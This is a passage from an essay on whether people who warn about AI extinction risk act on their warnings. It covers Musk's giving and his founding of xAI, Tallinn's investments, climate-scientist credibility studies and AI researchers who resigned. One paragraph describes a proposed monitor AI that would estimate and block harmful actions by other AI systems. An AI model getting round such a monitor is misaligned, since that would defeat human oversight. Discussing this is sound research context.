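Under Peter Singer's strong principle, Musk should have kept giving until giving more would have meant sacrificing something comparable in moral importance to the harm it prevented. He gave far less than that. If he had given away 99% of his fortune in 2015, he would still have had $119 million, and it is hard to think of anything he would then have lacked that is comparable to a child's life. His gift also fell short of Singer's milder principle, which lets people stop when giving more would mean sacrificing something morally significant.

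A founder can reply that his companies do more good than his donations would. Musk made this kind of argument in an email about his pay at Tesla, saying the money would help to settle Mars and so reduce existential risk. A colony on Mars might well outlast an asteroid strike on Earth, but it would offer little protection from hostile machines that could travel there too. But almost any owner could use this reply to count his own business as his contribution.

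Singer's principle is also a poor guide to what Musk believed about AI. Hardly anyone meets it, including Singer by his own account, and it does not favour any one cause. If AI researchers cannot use another billion dollars, the principle still requires a billionaire to give the money elsewhere, such as to a charity that hands out malaria nets. His failure to give it then has nothing to do with whether he fears AI.

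Liam Murphy's fair share, which is what each person would have to give if everyone who ought to give did so, is much easier to reach. Forbes counted 1,826 billionaires in 2015, with $7.05 trillion between them. If all of them had given the same share of their wealth as Musk did, they would have raised about $5.9 billion, more than 800 times what FLI awarded in the first round. For AI safety alone, then, Musk had given well over his fair share of anything researchers could have spent. (Murphy's principle covers a person's giving to all good causes together, and on global poverty a fair share would be far larger.)

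Singer has answered the fair-share view with another version of his pond example. Ten children are drowning and ten adults are standing by, but five of the adults walk away. If each of the others rescues one child and then goes home, each has done a fair share, but five children drown. Most people think that the adults who stayed should go back in. The example is convincing when the rescuer can see the child and knows that wading in will work, but a donor to AI research knows much less about whether a gift will help.

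A more practical test is how much money researchers could have used, and the evidence on this for the 2015 programme is unusually good. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that mostly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, followed the round closely because it was considering adding money. Its staff read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of their technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic. They decided that the $6 million available from Musk for this round would leave promising proposals without funding. After sitting in on the panel's final meeting, they calculated that another $1,186,000 would fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest, and they gave that amount.

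By this test, Musk's funding for the round fell about $1.2 million short, though he had already promised more than enough to cover the gap. The terms of his gift limited the programme more than its size did. He had capped the round at $6 million and required FLI to spend $2 million a year for three years. Because some good projects would last only one or two years, FLI would have struggled to spend the full amount under that rule. Open Philanthropy persuaded some applicants to lengthen their projects and paid for others that did not fit the schedule.

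The amount of money a field can use also depends on what donors have promised it. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants wondered whether such sums justified the effort of applying. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason why some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out, and why deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, was under-represented among the winners. A promise of $100 million over ten years might have attracted those researchers, though nobody could have spent $100 million well in 2015 alone.

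The practical test is the best guide to whether Musk's giving matched his warning, because it is the only one of these standards that depends on the state of AI research. By that test, his giving in 2015 came close to matching it.

### Small gifts and sincere belief

In a world of 8 billion people, a hypothetical $10 million gift that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. That is less than the few thousand dollars the best-studied health charities need to save a life. If the gift lowers the probability by only one in a hundred million, it saves 80 lives at $125,000 each, and malaria nets would be a much better use of the money unless the donor also counts future generations.

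Nobody can measure the effect of a research grant on the risk of extinction to within a factor of a hundred. Open Philanthropy did not expect to be able to judge confidently even how well the research projects had succeeded. Two donors could therefore agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone but disagree about whether to give anything to AI safety.

Suppose the donor cares only about himself and values his own life at $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use when weighing the cost of safety rules. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is then worth $10 to him. A billionaire might value his life more highly, but even at $10 billion, most of what Musk owned in 2015, the reduction would be worth only $10,000, so no selfish person would pay $10 million for it. Yet if all 8 billion people valued their lives at $10 million, the same reduction would be worth $80 billion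 to them together. A selfish person who believes in the risk therefore has good reason to vote for a tax that funds safety research but almost no reason to donate to it.

A small donation is therefore weak evidence that the donor doesn't believe the warning. The donor may believe it but care little about strangers, or may care a great deal but doubt that money helps. Musk has expressed this doubt himself, telling a podcast in 2025 that it is "very difficult" to give money away in a way that really benefits people (Lake, 2025, *Elon Musk, fresh off securing a $1 trillion pay package*). The 2015 round partly supports his view, since even a willing donor could not have spent a billion dollars on it.

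But the difficulty of giving well does not explain how he divided his donations. Lake cites an investigation in which the New York Times called his philanthropy "haphazard and largely self-serving". One example was a $20 million gift to schools in a Texas county where a SpaceX ship had blown up. That was twice what he had promised FLI to deal with what he considered the biggest existential threat. His largest AI-related gift, though, went to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory.

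### From OpenAI to xAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He has said that he wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. In 2026 he testified that the idea came from a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived (CNA's *Key moments in the Musk vs OpenAI trial*).

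By 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was losing to Google. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote to his co-founders, adding that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, according to WCBI's *Could anything but profit steer AI?*. His estimate was for competing to build AI and does not apply to safety research, where $1.2 million had made a visible difference three years earlier. He left OpenAI in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's work on AI (dates from Legum (2026), *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the following year.

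In March 2023 Musk signed FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. Other work on AI could continue.

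Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada earlier that month. He announced it in July, and in November it released a chatbot, Grok, which was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own tests. So he did not break the terms he had signed. It is also not hypocritical to support a pause that would bind everyone and then compete when nobody pauses. But his position was awkward, because a founder who starts behind gains more than anyone if the leaders stop for six months. Readers who knew about xAI had reason to treat his signature as weaker evidence that he feared the technology.

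In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The defendants said he had really wanted control, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that Musk had once demanded a 90% stake. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. When Musk's lawyer wanted to question an expert about extinction, the judge limited the testimony and remarked that it was "ironic" for Musk to be creating a company in the same field despite these risks.

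Musk answered that the technology would be safer in his hands. "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," he said during the trial, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Other company leaders give similar reasons. The man with the pentagram in Musk's own story about the demon also believes he can keep it under control, and Musk offered no evidence in that remark that his own control would be any better.

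### Musk's position in 2026

In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk said that humans would probably not be in charge in ten years and stood by his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster, as IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reported. His advice was to "enjoy the ride". If disaster means extinction, a 20% chance amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths.

Musk gave two reasons for carrying on. The first was that AI is unstoppable. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he said, and since all roads led to faster AI, a person could be sad about it or "join the club" (MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*). The second was that the most likely outcome is abundance for everybody. He thought people should probably not press an off button even if there were one, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu*.

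Musk's remark about the button matters more than his claim that AI is unstoppable. Someone who wants to stop AI but can't may reasonably say that his own company makes little difference. But if he wouldn't press the button, he is building AI because he thinks the gamble is worth taking, and he would have to defend it even if he could end it tomorrow. The remark also marks a change from 2023, when he asked for a temporary stop. The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, observed that Musk's optimism conveniently serves his own interests. That is a reason to examine his argument more closely, though it does not refute it.

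Musk was asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. He said yes, and added that all anyone can do is reduce the odds of a bad outcome (赵, *马斯克最新访谈*). His answer is good evidence that he is sincere, or at least consistent, because it explains how someone can believe in the danger of AI and go on building it. But it doesn't justify building it, because an astronaut accepts the risk for himself, while AI developers impose it on 8 billion people, most of whom nobody has asked.

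As a precaution, Musk proposed that leading companies give rivals a week or two to test each new model before release, and that governments step in if a developer ignored a serious warning. In September, after Amodei called for slower progress in AI, Musk posted "Dario is right", which Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported as support for slowing down. Three days later, according to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he explained that he had been referring to the seriousness of the danger, not endorsing a particular plan for regulation. He said that testing by rivals needed no new law and could begin at once. Since he controls one of the companies, he could start by opening its next model to the others, which would be a much smaller sacrifice for him than a pause.

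### Whether gifts can offset building

A factory owner who has polluted a town's wells can pay for clean water because chemists can measure the solvent and the town can price the water. Nobody knows how much an AI company adds to the risk of extinction or how much a donation reduces it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI company raises the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 because its rivals hurry to stay ahead. If $10 million of safety research lowers the chance by one in a million, the founder would need to give $1 billion to offset the increase. If the same sum lowers it by one in a hundred million, he would need to give $100 billion. Both figures assume that the last grant does as much good as the first, which was plainly untrue in 2015.

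Murphy's limit on giving caps what people owe for harms they could prevent, but it does not reduce what the founder owes. A person who helps to create a danger does not owe less because others have not given what they owe.

A gift can also add to the danger. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million to make AI safer, and the money helped start a company that he now considers reckless. That was nearly four times what he promised FLI, so his giving as a whole may well have sped up the technology more than it has made it safer. Nobody knows, because someone else might have founded a similar laboratory a year or two later.

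### Tallinn's investments and his critics

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. In the announcement of FLI's 2015 grants, he compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, which needs steering once it has picked up speed. He has since become one of the main private funders of AI safety. He does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made $16 million in grants in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he says that about half of his philanthropy does not appear in the fund's lists. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Dustin Moskovitz also invested.

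He defends his investment partly by saying that Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capitalists without him, perhaps on better terms, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. If so, his investment barely affected how fast the company grew. But it did change who received the profits, and he gives to safety research, which most other investors would not have done.

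He adds that his philanthropy rises and falls with his wealth, and that the world needs it more if AI advances quickly. Investing in AI companies would therefore work like insurance. If $10 million of shares would become $100 million with fast progress and nothing if progress stalled, the donor would have ten times as much to give in the dangerous case and would lose his money only when safety research was less urgent. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn has named a lack of ready money as one limit on his grants. Money he can spend only after the dangerous systems exist would come too late to do much good.

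One critic replied that an investment is also an endorsement. When a donor known for worrying about extinction buys shares in an AI company, engineers who share his worries may feel free to work there, and he may find it harder to criticise the company later. The critic argued that Tallinn and other worried donors should have agreed not to help another such company get started. He conceded that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and that the donors would have lost influence and profits. He also doubted whether the safety work Tallinn had paid for made up for the extra competition.

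Tallinn accepted much of this. He had worried at the time that investing might signal approval, and had discussed the risk with Nate Soares and others. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors who cared about safety had helped Anthropic with its early recruiting. He also said that the founders had not wanted venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a large part in their plans. Both points suggest that Tallinn's name was worth something to the company that a venture capitalist's was not, which weakens the claim that anyone else's money would have done just as well. Still, he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, though he allows that the difference may not be visible yet.

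Tallinn's defence is stronger than Musk's in one respect. Investing in a company that others would have funded anyway probably adds less to the danger than founding and running one, and Tallinn has kept donating enough to be useful to safety researchers. But his defence rests on his guess about what other investors would have done, and he stood to profit if the guess was right. The critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before he invests in it. He would give up little by doing so, and engineers who might otherwise take his investment as a recommendation would know what worried him.

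## Climate scientists and whether audiences punish inconsistency

Tallinn's critic assumed that people treat an investor's conduct as a sign of what he thinks. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions mostly by studying how people judge climate scientists, who are easy to accuse of inconsistency because they fly to conferences and heat their houses like everybody else. Shahzeen Attari, who studies energy use at Indiana University, told Grist that she began studying how audiences react after someone at her talk on energy consumption asked whether she had flown there.

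### The 2016 surveys

In 2016 Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published the results of two online surveys of Americans. Each participant read one of 18 short descriptions of a fictional climate researcher who advises an audience in a talk to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport. The descriptions differed in details of the researcher's own life, such as how energy-efficient the researcher's home was or how often he or she flew. Indiana University's press release, *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), gives the sample size as about 3,000, while Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* gives it as about 5,000.

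Participants said how far they agreed with six statements, such as "I doubt the researcher's credibility", and Attari's team combined the answers into a score from −1 to +1. In the follow-up paper by Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, researchers with efficient homes averaged 0.55 and those with wasteful homes 0.00 when a question after the talk brought up their home energy use. Frequent flying lowered scores less. Attari suspects that people see flying as part of a researcher's job and a huge house as a choice. Buying carbon offsets (paying for emission cuts elsewhere) undid only some of the harm.

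The penalty was large whether or not participants cared about climate change, so it can't be just an excuse that sceptics use. Participants' politics affected their attitudes to the researchers and their intention to use public transport, but not their intention to fly less or save energy at home. In the follow-up, conservatives gave lower credibility scores than liberals, but most of that difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for beliefs about climate change.

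The score probably exaggerates the loss of trust. One of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with the advice, and a participant who disagreed with it had just understood the description. Changing that one answer from "agree" to "disagree" lowers the score by 0.17, nearly a third of the difference in scores between the two homes.

### Support for laws, and recovery after reform

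In May 2017, Attari and colleagues surveyed 3,646 Americans to test whether a researcher's own energy use affects how people judge the policies he recommends. It might not, since a carbon tax works equally well whoever recommends it. The fictional researcher gave the same personal advice as before and also recommended one of six policies: regulating carbon dioxide, taxing it, building nuclear power stations, stabilising the population, investing in renewable energy or improving public transport. When asked about his home, he either described a modest, efficient one or admitted to a large one with high energy bills.

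His credibility averaged 0.51 with the efficient home and 0.07 with the wasteful one. Support for his policy was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he had the wasteful home, equivalent to one participant in five moving one step towards opposition. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 and may have been due to chance. The wasteful home therefore reduced support for his policy much less than it reduced trust in him.

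In every version of the talk, the researcher also told the audience to fly less and save energy at home. We therefore don't know how people would treat a researcher who asked only for a law and gave no advice that he failed to follow. No version left out his home, so the survey also can't show whether people penalized him for waste or rewarded him for thrift.

Some of the more dramatic figures in these papers are correlations. In the 2017 survey, 69 of the 81 participants who found the researcher most credible supported his carbon tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who found him least credible. But participants gave their view of the policy before they rated him, and some may have trusted him because they liked the tax. The figures on intentions to save energy have the same problem. In the statistical model, 32% of people with the lowest possible trust in the researcher would intend to save energy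 at home, compared with 92% of those with the highest. Average trust differed by only about a fifth of the scale between the two descriptions of his home, which would correspond to a rise in intentions from roughly 72% to 84%.

Another survey, of 1,772 people in March 2016, tested whether a researcher could regain trust by changing his behavior. Some participants read that he still flew all over the world to give talks, others that he had cut down to two flights a year, and others that he had given up flying. Three more versions described similar degrees of change at home. Researchers who had reformed scored about as well as low-footprint researchers had in the earlier surveys. Partial reform was enough, although at home it meant only efficient light bulbs and a new thermostat setting. These changes save a small part of the energy a large house uses, so participants were evidently responding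 more to signs of effort than to the size of the emissions cut.

### What listeners infer from inconsistency

The best non-survey evidence comes from Connecticut, where the Solarize campaign promoted household solar panels in 56 towns between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador" who encouraged neighbours to sign up, but about two-thirds of the ambassadors did not install panels through the campaign themselves. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues compared the towns in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018). In the near-final draft of the paper, towns whose ambassador had installed panels gained about 19 more installations than the others (95% confidence interval 4 to 34).

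Enthusiastic ambassadors might both buy panels and recruit harder. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that some ambassadors had roofs unsuitable for panels, which does not depend on their enthusiasm. This method gave a difference of 27 installations. It assumes that an ambassador's roof affects recruitment only by determining whether the ambassador can install panels, but a shady street could also discourage the neighbours. The main result still held when the researchers allowed for the number of suitable homes in each town.

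Kraft-Todd and colleagues then ran online experiments to find out why the ambassador's own panels mattered. In one, with 200 participants, willingness to install averaged 5.06 on a seven-point scale when the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 when he had not. In another, with 399, participants also read that they had overheard his private opinion of solar power. His own panels then made only about a third as much difference. Participants were much more willing to install panels when he had none but privately believed in them (4.89) than when he had them but privately doubted them (2.46). The panels evidently worked mostly as a costly signal of belief, and mattered less once people had better evidence of what he believed. A third experiment found a smaller effect of the same kind for four other unusual habits, such as wearing a face mask when ill and buying only second-hand goods.

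Jillian Jordan and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that we dislike hypocrites because, by condemning others, they falsely suggest that they behave well themselves. *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes their five studies. Participants thought worse of a character who condemned illegal downloading while doing it than of one who did it and flatly denied it. But they judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a fault and admitted to it, no more harshly than people who had the same fault and kept quiet. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not make participants less critical.

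Admitting inconsistency is less useful to someone trying to persuade. The researcher in Attari's study admitted his high bills when asked, and still lost credibility. An audience can forgive a speaker for living like everyone else and still conclude that he doesn't think the problem is very urgent.

### Advocates who seem too virtuous

If conduct is evidence of belief, an advocate who gives up more should persuade more people. But people can resent someone whose example makes them look bad, which psychologists call do-gooder derogation. *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) tested both effects in an online survey. It recruited 2,362 people and analysed responses from 2,204, after removing those who were probably outside the United States.

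Participants read about Katherine Branner, who recommends a renewable electricity plan costing about 10% more than the standard one. She was described as either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour. In the "unsustainable" version, she used a lot of energy, ate a lot of meat and had not got round to buying the plan. In the "somewhat sustainable" version, she had bought it, ate less meat than before and avoided flying when she could. In the "highly sustainable" version, she never flew, ate no meat or cheese, and her home was among the most efficient 1%. Participants rated her credibility from −1 to +1 and their own interest in the plan from 1 to 5.

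| Branner's lifestyle | Scientist: credibility | Scientist: interest in plan | Neighbour: credibility | Neighbour: interest in plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 2.57 | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 3.08 | 0.59 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 2.97 | 0.56 | 2.95 |

Inconsistency hurt the scientist more than the neighbour, perhaps because people hold experts to a higher standard. Neither gained anything from being highly rather than somewhat sustainable. Across both, interest was 0.1 points lower for the highly sustainable Branner than for the somewhat sustainable one, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.09), so the evidence that audiences punish great virtue is weak. There is better evidence that they don't reward it, which casts some doubt on critics' claim that they would listen if the speaker gave up more.

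### What these surveys cannot show

In most of these experiments, people read a few lines about a stranger and then, within minutes, said what they might do. None tracked whether participants later flew less, bought the electricity plan or wrote to a politician, and Attari and colleagues note that they don't know how long the effects last. Even a lasting change of opinion might not change a law, because legislators respond more to organised activists than to public opinion. The participants Attari's and Kraft-Todd's teams recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk were also not typical of the country. In the 2017 survey, about 40% called themselves liberal or extremely liberal and 14% conservative or extremely conservative.

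The descriptions also make inconsistency unusually prominent and certain, since participants learned little else about the speaker and had no reason to doubt what they were told. In real life, opponents often supply the information, and it may be wrong. Shortly after the 2016 study appeared, the climate contrarian Anthony Watts published aerial photographs of six climate scientists' homes and accused the owners of hypocrisy because he saw no solar panels on the roofs. Three of the scientists said they had panels that the photographs missed, and a fourth, Michael Mann, said he paid extra for wind power, according to Inside Climate News. A 2023 paper, *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, argues that people mostly make this charge to dismiss a message that threatens them. If so, hostile critics may soon point to another inconsistency after a speaker removes one, even if sincere listeners are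 satisfied.

### Whether one person's emissions matter

Audience reactions don't settle whether a climate scientist does anything wrong by flying. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in *It's Not My Fault* (2005) that individuals have no moral obligation to avoid even a pointless drive in a car that burns a lot of petrol. He reasoned that global warming will happen without the drive, and that the drive alone would not cause it. He compared it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood anyway. He also considered and rejected a series of moral principles that might condemn the drive. He thought we should get governments to act, and that a person can enjoy a Sunday drive while campaigning for a law against it.

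Shelly Kagan gave the standard reply to arguments of this kind in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers make no difference, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds, so each customer causes the death of one chicken on average. John Broome applied similar reasoning to the climate in *Against Denialism* (2019). The weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that a single drive will change which storms occur and whom they kill. Nobody can predict whether that drive will do harm or good, but the extra carbon dioxide makes harm slightly more likely.

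Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) estimates that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death from heat by 2100. A return flight between New York and Paris emits about a tonne per passenger, so a researcher who took 20 such flights a year for 30 years would cause about 0.14 deaths in expectation. The estimate depends on how much others emit and how well people adapt to heat. Some philosophers also think Kagan's averages are too high, because airlines don't cancel a plane whenever one passenger stays at home. That objection doesn't apply to the Sunday driver, whose car burns petrol whatever anyone else does.

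Broome seems right that individual emissions matter, but his reasoning doesn't show that a climate scientist should avoid flying to give talks. Suppose a talk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a law to pass that prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions. The talk then prevents 1,000 tonnes in expectation, far more than the flight emits. This argument doesn't justify flights to conferences where the speaker will change nobody's mind.

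In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome separated a duty not to harm others from a duty to make the world better, which correspond roughly to the duty from contribution and the duty of beneficence. He thought people could meet the first duty by offsetting their emissions, while improving the world was mainly a task for governments. Offsetting works only if the payment reduces emissions elsewhere. Delegates to the 2015 climate talks in Paris could offset a return flight from New York for $1.75, which seems too little to remove a whole tonne of emissions. Survey participants who gave offsets only partial credit may have had a similar doubt.

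### Pressing for laws instead

Many climate scientists agree with Sinnott-Armstrong that advocates should put their effort into changing policy. Mann, who studies past climates, wrote that personal responsibility plays a role but that any real solution needs policy change, including a price on carbon. In *The New Climate War* (2021), he also argued that focusing on personal habits helps fossil fuel companies by drawing attention away from regulation. The oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint in its advertising in the 2000s.

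Kevin Anderson, a British climate scientist who gave up flying, is the best-known advocate for the other side. In *Hypocrites in the air* (2013), he asked who was responsible for beginning radical emissions cuts, and extended his argument from academics to any politician, journalist or business leader who calls for them. Someone with enough time can act on both positions, but they conflict when a scientist must choose between flying to meet ministers and not flying at all. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, made a sensible compromise. By 2016 she was flying only to meetings that dealt with international climate policy or supported international development, and offered to join other conferences by video.

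Pressing for laws can also damage a scientist's credibility. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed Americans fictional academic profiles with political posts based on real tweets. Participants rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. Those posts signalled a party, though, and a scientist can argue for a carbon tax without signalling one. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, surveyed 2,856 Americans about a scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest. They expected the scientist's involvement to reduce support for oil and gas drilling, but it did not. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, tested whether activism makes environmental scientists seem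 biased or less competent. These experiments examined political activity rather than whether scientists follow their own advice, so they neither replicate nor contradict Attari's results.

### What would correspond to a footprint in AI

Nobody appears to have tested whether the climate results apply to people who warn about AI. An experiment could present the same warning from speakers with different personal involvement in AI, and it could treat at least three things as the equivalent of a carbon footprint.

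For people who warn about AI, the nearest equivalent to flying is using AI products. A researcher who fears AI but writes code with a chatbot gives the developer money and perhaps useful data. The sums are tiny. A subscription at $20 a month provides about one part in 83 million of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Kagan's reply still applies, since many small payments together persuade investors to fund larger models. But no one has an estimate like Bressler's for how much a subscription adds to the risk of extinction. People who warn about AI also seldom ask the public to stop using chatbots, whereas the researcher in Attari's experiments told his audience to save energy and then wasted it. Someone who uses a chatbot while calling for a law is not breaking his own advice, so the climate experiments give little reason to expect audiences to punish him much.

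Owning shares is harder to classify. Someone who buys shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not the company, whereas an investor in a funding round, as Tallinn was at Anthropic, gives the company money to build with. Many people also own small stakes in AI developers through their pensions, without having chosen them. Audiences may care most about the conflict of interest that a large stake creates. A speaker who would profit from fast progress has a reason to play down the danger or to favour rules that suit his company. Listeners would want to know about the shares even if selling them would not make anyone safer.

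Someone who works on AI models contributes far more to the technology he warns about than any person's carbon footprint contributes to global warming. An average person causes about one part in 8 billion of the world's emissions. In a hypothetical AI company with 2,000 technical staff, each does on average one part in 2,000 of the company's technical work. Such an employee cannot easily argue that his contribution is negligible. He can say that the company would replace him, or that his work makes the models safer, but he would need evidence about his own job to support either claim. His closest counterpart in the climate debate is a geologist who finds oil for a living and warns about global warming, and none of these experiments included one.

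Kraft-Todd's results suggest that such an employee might still persuade people who had good evidence of what he privately believed. Listeners who trust Coxon's account of executives' private fears might take those executives' public warnings more seriously, even though the executives continue to build AI. An experiment could check this by giving participants the same warning from a researcher who builds models, one who has resigned, or one who never worked for an AI company, and asking whether they support a particular law. It would need to describe all three researchers as equally expert, because people may trust an insider who has seen the systems first-hand, and that trust could hide any penalty for helping to build them.

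## AI researchers who left their jobs or changed their work

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from AI researchers who resigned or changed fields because of the danger they saw. Some gave up very little, but one risked most of his family's savings.

### What each of them gave up

Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up the least. He was 75 when he left Google in 2023, ten years after it had paid $44 million for a company he had founded with two students. He told The New York Times, in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (2023), that he had not wanted to criticise Google or its competitors publicly until he had quit. He then posted that Google had acted very responsibly, and that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He told MIT Technology Review that he had also left because he was getting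 too old for technical work that involved remembering lots of details. He risked his scientific legacy more than his income, since he also told the Times that part of him regretted his life's work.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton and Yann LeCun, is a professor in Montreal and had no company job to leave. In 2023 he began to move his research towards safety and told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, and gave up the scientific directorship of Mila, the research institute he had founded. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm,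 and block the action if that probability is too high. Bengio kept his professorship, so he has mainly given up time and other research he could have done.

Bilal Chughtai worked on safety at Google DeepMind. On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he announced that he had recently resigned too. "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*. Life.ru's *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026) dates his departure to July. If that is right, he was not following Coxon's example when he left. Chughtai gave up a job that he could presumably have kept, but he has not published what it was worth. His colleague Josh Engels left in August for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Engels had turned down offers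 from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026). Those offers may well have been worth more than the job he left.

Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left the company. He worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic from May 2026. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He would have received his first shares in about November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires. Coxon kept the shares he already had in OpenAI.

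Daniel Kokotajlo risked the most. He left his AI governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. Vox published the terms in May, and within days OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the clause, so Kokotajlo kept both his shares and his freedom to criticise. If he still has the shares, they are probably worth much more now, because OpenAI's valuation has risen from about $86 billion in early 2024 to a reported $1.25 trillion (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026).

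### Resignation as evidence of belief

An example with invented figures shows how strongly a costly signal such as resignation can indicate sincerity. Suppose 2,000 employees of AI companies say publicly that AI may kill everyone, and half of them mean it. Suppose also that 5% of the sincere employees would give up unvested shares and leave in protest, but only 0.5% of the insincere ones would. Then 50 sincere employees and 5 insincere ones would leave. A listener who was 50% confident that an employee was sincere should be about 91% confident after seeing that employee leave, since 50 of the 55 who leave are sincere.

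Of the 1,945 employees who stay, 950 are sincere, or 49%. Staying hardly counts against anyone, because nearly everybody stays whatever they believe.

The strength of the signal depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is ten to one in this example. If the prospect of fame tempted more of the insincere employees, so that 2.5% of them left, a resignation would raise the figure only to 67%. The listener's initial estimate also matters. With the original ratio, someone who began at 10% should end at 53%, while someone who began at 90% should end at 99%. Resignations should therefore have the most effect on fairly suspicious listeners, including those who think that warnings from AI companies are marketing.

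By this standard Hinton's departure shows little, since many people retire by 75 for reasons unrelated to extinction. His remarks about his own work are better evidence. Bengio has now spent more than three years of a distinguished career on safety, which would be strange if he didn't believe in the danger. Kokotajlo sent the strongest signal. Keeping his money doesn't weaken that signal, because he could not have counted on keeping it when he refused to sign. His refusal most directly shows that he distrusted OpenAI, but he also told The New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

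Coxon's resignation is strong evidence too. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He did gain fame, but he could hardly have predicted how much.

None of this shows that the warnings are true. LeCun knows the technology about as well as Hinton and Bengio do, and he has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. All three appear sincere, so we can't judge who is right by their sincerity. Coxon might have helped settle the question by publishing evidence from inside the companies, but he released none. He reported what other insiders believe. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him and wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Listeners can reasonably give some weight to the fears of people who see unreleased models,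 but those fears are only indirect evidence about the models.

### Complicity and freedom to speak

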